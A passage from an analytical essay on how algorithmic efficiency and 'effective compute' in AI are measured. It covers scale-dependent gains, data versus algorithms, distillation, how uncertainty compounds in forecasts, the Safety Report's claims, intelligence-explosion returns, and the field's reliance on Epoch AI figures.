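The improvements the team treated as constant may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and both find that the gain keeps rising with compute. Replacing the team's factor of 2 with 7 would raise the revised total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. That is closer to 22,000, but the closer match is weak evidence because the studies disagree so much.

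### Better data as the rival explanation

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of these gains come from better data and are wrongly called algorithmic. He writes from experience in the field that few truly algorithmic improvements have had a massive effect in recent years. His main exceptions are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and post-training, and he notes that both depend heavily on the right datasets. He thinks better data has had a far larger effect than most other improvements.

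The evidence about data is mostly about how developers work and what they spend. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which sells training data, had over $1 billion in revenue, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. Spending on this scale is good evidence that data improves the models, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

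The efficiency gain from distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can be quantified more definitely. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. If developers achieved gains of that size repeatedly, they could explain a fast measured rate of efficiency improvement.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly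 multiple-choice.

Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these savings multiplied, the total gain would be 44-fold. But when the researchers compared the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 recipe and data, the gain was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. The effects on scores may be mostly independent, but the compute savings did not multiply, just as they did not in the ablation experiments.

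Even at a fixed scale, a dataset's efficiency has no single value, because it also depends on the tests. The Pile, which includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the 2019 web pages, probably because the tests contain little such material. A programming test might have ranked the datasets differently.

Patel and Han doubt that their result holds for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so every bad page hurts it, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text without getting much worse. Strict filtering may even do harm if it leaves so little text that the developer must repeat it dozens of times. Another study, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps less as compute grows and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Model improvements could be more valuable at large scale than the factor of 3.7 suggests,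 because many of them keep big training runs from failing, a benefit that an experiment with small models doesn't measure.

The disagreement between the two explanations is partly about what to measure. The estimate of 22,000 comes from losses on standard texts such as WikiText. Training on carefully chosen exam-style material can raise test scores without making a model much better at predicting WikiText. Scale-dependence is therefore the more likely explanation for the older estimates, which use loss, and data for the newer ones, which use test scores. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the data, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. They cite a study that found most common web datasets to be within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, although the study claimed a 10-fold gain for its own data.

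Neither explanation accounts for all the evidence. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his 2026 review without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this, but improvements that help only at larger scale can't. However, some studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic text and still found very fast gains, which counts against the data explanation.

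Both experiments also yield gains far below Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, though that guess includes post-training, which neither experiment tested. The revised total of 3,360 leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained and works out to 2.1-fold a year if it covers the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. The data experiment found 1.57-fold a year.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a rough check that combines several causes. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, nearly 600 times as much. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to software tuned to the hardware and 8 to better data. These factors multiply to exactly 600, but he guessed most of them, so the example shows only that such a mixture is plausible. (He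 describes himself as far from an expert on the subject.)

### Why effective compute needs parallel lines

Multiplying training compute by an efficiency gain treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more compute. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, this assumes that the improvement moves every point on the line left by the same distance. If the improvement makes the line steeper instead, the distance, and therefore the multiplier, depends on the level of capability. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that improvements in image recognition mostly acted like extra compute.

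Suppose an old method and a new one both score 50 points with 10²⁰ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with the old method and 15 with the new one.

| Compute used with the new method (FLOP) | Score | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 50 | 10²⁰ | 1× |
| 10²² | 80 | 10²³ | 10× |
| 10²⁴ | 110 | 10²⁶ | 100× |

Someone who asks how much more efficient the new method is could get any of these answers. Even a single compute budget gives two. Matching the new method's score at 10²⁴ FLOP would take 100 times as much compute with the old method. The old method scores 90 with 10²⁴ FLOP, and the new method reaches that score with about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, only a 22-fold reduction. The two figures differ because the lines are not parallel.

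Suppose a developer adopts the new method and then raises its compute from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP without inventing anything else. Relative to the old method, its efficiency rises from 10-fold to 100-fold and its effective compute rises 1,000-fold. Relative to the new method, its efficiency stays the same and its effective compute rises 100-fold, as much as its actual compute. Both calculations are correct, but an analyst who used the old method as the reference would report rapid algorithmic progress even though the developer's algorithms had not changed during the scale-up.

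Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their own extrapolation. They consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that get more compute each year but no new algorithms. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

Efficiency also improves more slowly when compute is held fixed. Using the paper's first version, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, when compute was growing, with a 155-fold gain for someone who used 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. The first gain is a doubling about every 7 months, and the second about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so a developer with a small, fixed amount of compute who had already switched would have seen much slower progress.

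Distillation also breaks the definition, because part of the compute is in another model's training run. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses 3 × 10²³ FLOP to distill it into a small one that nearly matches it. If we count only the small model's run, efficiency has risen 33-fold. But the company can't use this gain to get the results of a 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from its 10²⁵ FLOP budget, because it has no larger model to distill from. Ho notes that distillation moves the line to the left without giving access to higher capabilities.

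If the teacher's compute is included, the efficiency gain depends on how many small models the company trains. With one small model, the two runs together used 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the large model alone, so there is no gain. If the company trains ten such small models and divides the teacher's compute equally among them, each one accounts for 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the gain is nearly 8-fold.

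Multiplying compute by efficiency gains can also count the same progress twice. Byrnes describes a company whose chips run at 60 percent of their rated speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60 percent, which they could fairly call a 1.5-fold improvement. But an outsider who assumes constant utilization has already counted that improvement in the growth of compute, so multiplying by 1.5 would overstate effective compute by 50 percent. Byrnes suspects that something like this explains part of Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate that algorithms improve about 4-fold a year, though he admits the estimate confuses him.

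### Three years of growth

The uncertainty compounds quickly in forecasts. If training compute grows 4 to 6 times a year, it grows 64- to 216-fold over three years, or 125-fold at the usual rate of 5 times a year. The table multiplies that 125 by three years of efficiency growth at different rates.

| Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency gain over three years | Growth in effective compute over three years |
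|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (Patel and Han) | 3.9× | about 480× |
| 2× | 8× | 1,000× |
| 3× | 27× | about 3,400× |
| 10× | 1,000× | 125,000× |
| 50× | 125,000× | over 15 million× |

Across Ho's 80 percent range of 2 to 50, the efficiency term alone changes the result by a factor of more than 15,000, while the range for compute changes it by a factor of 3.4. A forecast of effective compute is therefore in practice a forecast of algorithmic efficiency, even though the better-measured compute trend is its other factor.

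The table also assumes that efficiency would improve at the same rate however fast compute grew. If part of the efficiency gain comes from running existing methods at larger scale, slower growth in compute would also slow efficiency gains.

### What the measure is still good for

Effective compute is still useful for comparing similar methods at similar scales. In the experiments, most changes to transformers since 2017 saved a roughly constant share of compute, at least in small models, so a single factor describes them fairly well. Developers use effective compute this way when deciding which changes to adopt. In Amodei's example, a 2-fold "compute multiplier" lets a company reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. The company doesn't need to know how the change would have performed on a 2017 budget.

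A single factor can also summarize a historical period if the author names the reference method and the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single factor with a function that gives a different gain for each level of compute. This is more accurate, but it requires experiments at many scales, and nobody has published such experiments for the largest models.

Forecasters can defend the measure by arguing that they often don't need to know where the gains come from. In the example with two lines, a developer who raises compute 5-fold a year sees efficiency rise 2.2-fold a year relative to the old method, so effective compute grows 11-fold a year. A forecaster who wrongly attributes the efficiency gain to a steady flow of inventions will still correctly predict 11-fold growth as long as compute keeps growing 5-fold a year. If compute growth falls to 2-fold a year, the forecaster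 will predict that effective compute grows 89-fold over three years, but the true figure will be 23-fold.

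## Which shared claims about AI progress rest on which figures

Forecasters who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years and those who expect a plateau often start from the same claims about inputs. Most broad surveys of the field contain some version of four claims: resources for AI are growing very fast, the largest models take several times more training compute each year, a given capability keeps getting cheaper, and compute and algorithms together improve at a roughly known rate. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so it is a useful test of how carefully experts word these claims.

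### Resources for AI are growing very fast

The Safety Report says that compute, algorithmic improvements and data "have grown exponentially in recent years". The evidence for spending and chips is at least this strong. The largest technology companies' accounts show capital spending growing by about 72 percent a year, and Nvidia's accounts show similar growth from the seller's side. "Exponentially" is slightly imprecise for chips, because growth in the computing power sold each quarter slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year.

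To show how much companies are investing, the Safety Report cites plans by Meta to spend $65 billion and by OpenAI to spend $500 billion. Meta's plan was for 2025 alone, and the company ended up spending $72.2 billion. OpenAI's was for a project lasting several years, so the two figures aren't comparable. Actual spending from company accounts would have been better evidence.

The claim is weakest for data. The Safety Report says that training datasets have grown 2.5-fold a year on average, citing a paper first published in 2022. But the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive recent models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the largest datasets are still growing at that rate.

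### The largest training runs grow several-fold a year

The Safety Report puts growth in training compute for "the most compute-intensive models" at about fivefold a year. It is correct to limit the claim to those models, because the best models are not always the largest. The report's sentence leaves out that the evidence for this rate is strong up to early 2024 and thin afterwards.

Stanford HAI makes the stronger claim that training compute "has continued to rise" and can be estimated even though companies have stopped reporting other details. But for closed models, such estimates often depend on leaks, vague statements or test scores. Stanford HAI warns that it cannot fully support its recent comparison of American and Chinese models, because American developers have not reported their training compute.

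Its overview also says that the computing power "behind these models" has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. This is Epoch AI's growth rate for the world's AI chips, most of which are not training notable models. The Stanford HAI and Safety Report figures therefore measure different things, though a reader could easily conclude that the two disagree about training runs.

The Safety Report also says that frontier training runs already cost about $500 million. Its two references for this are Epoch AI's general trends page and Epoch AI's estimate for a single model, Grok 4.

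The claim is even less secure when it is about the future. The Safety Report says that growth at current rates is technically feasible until around 2030. It cites a 2024 analysis in which Epoch AI found that chip production could support a training run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, while existing growth would require only 10,000 times. That tenfold margin depends on compute growing only about 3.7 times a year over the seven years from 2023 to 2030. At the fivefold annual rate that the Safety Report gives elsewhere, compute would grow about 78,000-fold, and the margin would nearly disappear.

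### A given capability gets cheaper

The Safety Report describes AI systems as having become "substantially more capable, affordable, and widely adopted" and gives no rate in that passage. This is a reasonable summary, because nearly all the studies find that matching an older model takes less compute or money over time, but their estimates of how much less vary widely.

Elsewhere the Safety Report says that efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year, and its summary projects the same range for future years. That range comes from the first version of the study by Ho and colleagues, but the report's reference list cites the conference version, which has a much wider interval.

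In a passage for policymakers, the Safety Report calls the estimates "highly uncertain", then says that if progress continued at the upper bound, developers could match existing capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But at the upper bound of sixfold a year, efficiency gains would cut the compute needed by about 1,300-fold in four years. A 10- to 100-fold saving over the same period requires gains of only 1.8- to 3.2-fold a year, which is near the lower bound. A regulator who relied on this passage could seriously underestimate how soon small developers might match today's best models.

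The meaning of "cheaper" also varies. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and, it says, comparable results on several tests. Fewer parameters usually make a model cheaper to run, but not necessarily cheaper to train. The results aren't very close either. On a high-school mathematics competition, one of Stanford HAI's examples, its chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1 percent and Grok 4 scoring 92.7 percent.

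### Compute and algorithms grow at a known combined rate

Multiplying the Safety Report's fivefold annual growth in compute by its two- to sixfold annual efficiency gains gives a combined rate of 10 to 30 times a year. Using the conference version's efficiency interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year widens that range to 7.5 to 320. *From AGI to ASI* gives a single figure of about 10, but the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence.

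Forecasters who use the combined rate in their models tend to be more open about its weaknesses. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, modeled when AI will automate AI research and development. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) lists two key uncertainties, which are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can do. At current rates of growth in compute and algorithmic progress, the model predicts that software efficiency will rise between 1,000-fold and 100 million-fold by 2035.

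The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, used to show effective compute by default on its forecasting website. It now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The project explains that effective compute can't be defined without some measure of capability, and that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught".

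The change affects the display more than the underlying model. To convert effective compute into index points, the forecasters assume that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points and that research currently adds a constant number each year. This treats the lines on the chart of capability against compute as parallel, which is wrong if some improvements work better at larger scale.

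### Shared inputs, different forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI. It estimates the effective compute this would take in three ways, by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the speedup that AI gives programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, is somewhat more confident because all three give similar dates.

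The agreement is evidence, but the methods are not fully independent because all three use the same projection of effective compute. If companies built data centers more slowly than expected, all three dates would move later. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, calls the input data "somewhat rough". The group had not updated the data since December 2025, and Halstead now expects more capital spending. But he lowered the model's probability that AI reaches this level by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, partly to allow for factors nobody has thought of.

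A May 2026 Epoch AI newsletter uses similar evidence about compute to argue that growth at the leading companies can't continue for long without a transformation of the economy. It says AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, and the companies leading the construction already spend most of their operating profits on it. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and the chips would keep improving, so the newsletter does not predict that progress will stop. Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI*, gives a more optimistic outlook, saying that the trends appear set to continue through 2030.

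These forecasts can both be right. If AI automates most coding by 2029, that may happen before the leading companies run short of chips, and the resulting economic growth could pay for more chips. If automation takes longer, slower growth in compute could delay it further. Both sides can accept the same 2025 figures because they disagree about whether AI will become capable enough before money or chips run short.

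Another disagreement is about how much additional compute will improve AI. The Safety Report includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. All four start from the growth seen so far. In one, progress stalls because larger training runs bring diminishing returns or investment falls. In another, progress speeds up because AI systems increasingly contribute to AI research.

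The record up to 2025 fits any of these scenarios. For example, GPT-4.5 improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI discontinued it. The Safety Report takes this as a sign that more compute may not bring a proportionate increase in economic value. Even if we knew GPT-4.5's training compute accurately, we would not know whether customers will pay for the next, larger model.

### When the efficiency rate decides the answer

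At least one major AI forecast depended on an estimate of algorithmic progress. Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" model estimated how much training compute human-level AI would need and converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in compute. Her median date was about 2050. According to a review by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the writer Scott Alexander argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two later models, one from Epoch AI, that estimate the compute requirement in the same way as Cotra's.

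The rate matters even more to the debate about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research, their discoveries make AI researchers better or more numerous, and progress accelerates without more chips. Whether this could happen depends largely on the returns to research effort, usually written *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* = 2, for example, doubling cumulative effort quadruples efficiency.

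When AI systems do all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. In one example, the amount of research they do in a year rises in proportion to efficiency, and the first doubling of total effort takes a year. The second doubling requires twice as much work as the first. If *r* is 1.5, efficiency has risen 2.8-fold by then, so the second doubling takes about eight and a half months and each later one is shorter. If *r* is 0.5, efficiency has risen 1.4-fold and the second doubling takes about 17 months.

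Researchers estimate *r* from past data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of total research effort, both measured in doublings. As an illustrative figure, suppose total effort grew fourfold a year, which is two doublings. If efficiency grew threefold a year (1.58 doublings), *r* would be 0.79 and progress would slow down. If it grew tenfold (3.32 doublings), *r* would be 1.66 and progress would accelerate.

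Some existing estimates of *r* are above 1 and others are below it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that these estimates assume efficiency grows 3-fold a year, which they consider conservative. Ho now thinks the rate is closer to 10-fold and writes that this should raise estimates of *r* "several-fold". By the calculation above, the higher rate raises them 2.1-fold, whatever the growth in research effort. This would move any estimate between about 0.5 and 1 above the threshold of 1.

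Scale-dependence lowers *r* because part of the past efficiency gain came from larger training runs rather than from researchers' work. Forethought's doubling times are about 7 months with growing compute and 13 months with fixed compute, which suggests that roughly half the doublings came from scale. The table applies this share to the example.

| Yearly efficiency gain | *r* if research produced all of it | *r* if half the doublings came from scale |
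|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 10× | 1.66 | 0.83 |

Only one of the four combinations gives an *r* above 1. If research effort had grown twofold a year instead of fourfold, every number in the table would double and only one would be below 1. Someone could therefore find defensible inputs to argue for or against an intelligence explosion.

The correction for scale is uncertain because it comes from experiments on small models. It also applies less clearly to better training data, which might improve models without larger training runs. Ho adds that much more capable AI researchers might find improvements that work well at a fixed scale, though he suspects people would already have found them if they were easy to find.

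After weighing both corrections, Ho considers an intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, but still possible. He puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year at roughly 15 percent. The AI Futures Project has also changed its model to account for the training runs needed to use new methods, and the change makes very fast progress less likely. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on how much research can be done in parallel could delay runaway progress even after AI takes over the research.

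### Reliance on one institute

Many of the figures in this debate come from Epoch AI, even when a reader finds them in several places.

| Publication | Figures that come from Epoch AI or its researchers |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Growth in training compute, efficiency and dataset size; cost of the largest runs; feasibility of growth to 2030 |
| Stanford HAI | Number of notable models; training compute; chip performance; world computing capacity |
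| Our World in Data | Computing performance per dollar |
| AI Futures Project | Capability index |

Epoch AI also helped produce the Safety Report. Ho was in the writing group, and his colleagues Jaime Sevilla and Jean-Stanislas Denain were informal reviewers. Asking the people who know the data best is not improper, but the Safety Report's agreement with Epoch AI does not count as a second measurement.

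Our World in Data's chart of performance per dollar takes every chip's speed and price from Epoch AI. Its other listed source, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, supplies only the consumer prices used to adjust for inflation. Our World in Data says it processed the data itself.

Reuse is harder to spot when a publication calculates something new from the borrowed figures. Stanford HAI reports that AI data centers had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand. That figure is the rated power of the chips that Epoch AI estimates companies have sold, multiplied by about 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment. It is therefore not separate evidence about the size of the industry, and any error in the chip count carries over to it.

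Stanford HAI also observes that computing capacity has grown closely in line with investment. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips largely from the sellers' revenue, which is the buyers' spending, so capacity and investment would tend to match anyway.

Copied figures can also be out of date because Epoch AI has since updated the originals. Stanford HAI puts world AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its chart shows capacity growing by 3.9 million in the third quarter of that year but only 0.5 million in the fourth, which suggests that data for some sellers were missing. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million.

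Several bodies measure inputs independently. The most important are the companies, whose accounts and disclosures can be used to check figures for spending and Nvidia's chip sales. SemiAnalysis and investment analysts also estimate chip sales, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have run experiments on efficiency. For data centers, Stanford HAI uses energy figures from the International Energy Agency and counts from Cloudscene, which lists 5,427 in the United States. But a count of buildings is a poor guide to computing power, as Stanford HAI acknowledges. The training compute of closed models has the fewest independent checks.

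Relying on one institute is less worrying because Epoch AI publishes much of its data and code and records many of its corrections, so outsiders can look for mistakes. Parker Whitfill, whose work on selection bias challenged the efficiency estimates, also found a bug in the code for the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, though fixing it didn't change the results much. Ho reported the bug in his own review, where he also called the selection-bias argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his study.

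The selection-bias argument is the more important of the two. Anyone with the code can find a programming error, but Whitfill had to question an assumption that the code implemented correctly. Open data makes this kind of criticism easier, but it doesn't include what companies keep secret. An outsider can check how Epoch AI calculated GPT-4.5's training compute from a chip count and a training time, but only OpenAI and its suppliers know whether those numbers are right.
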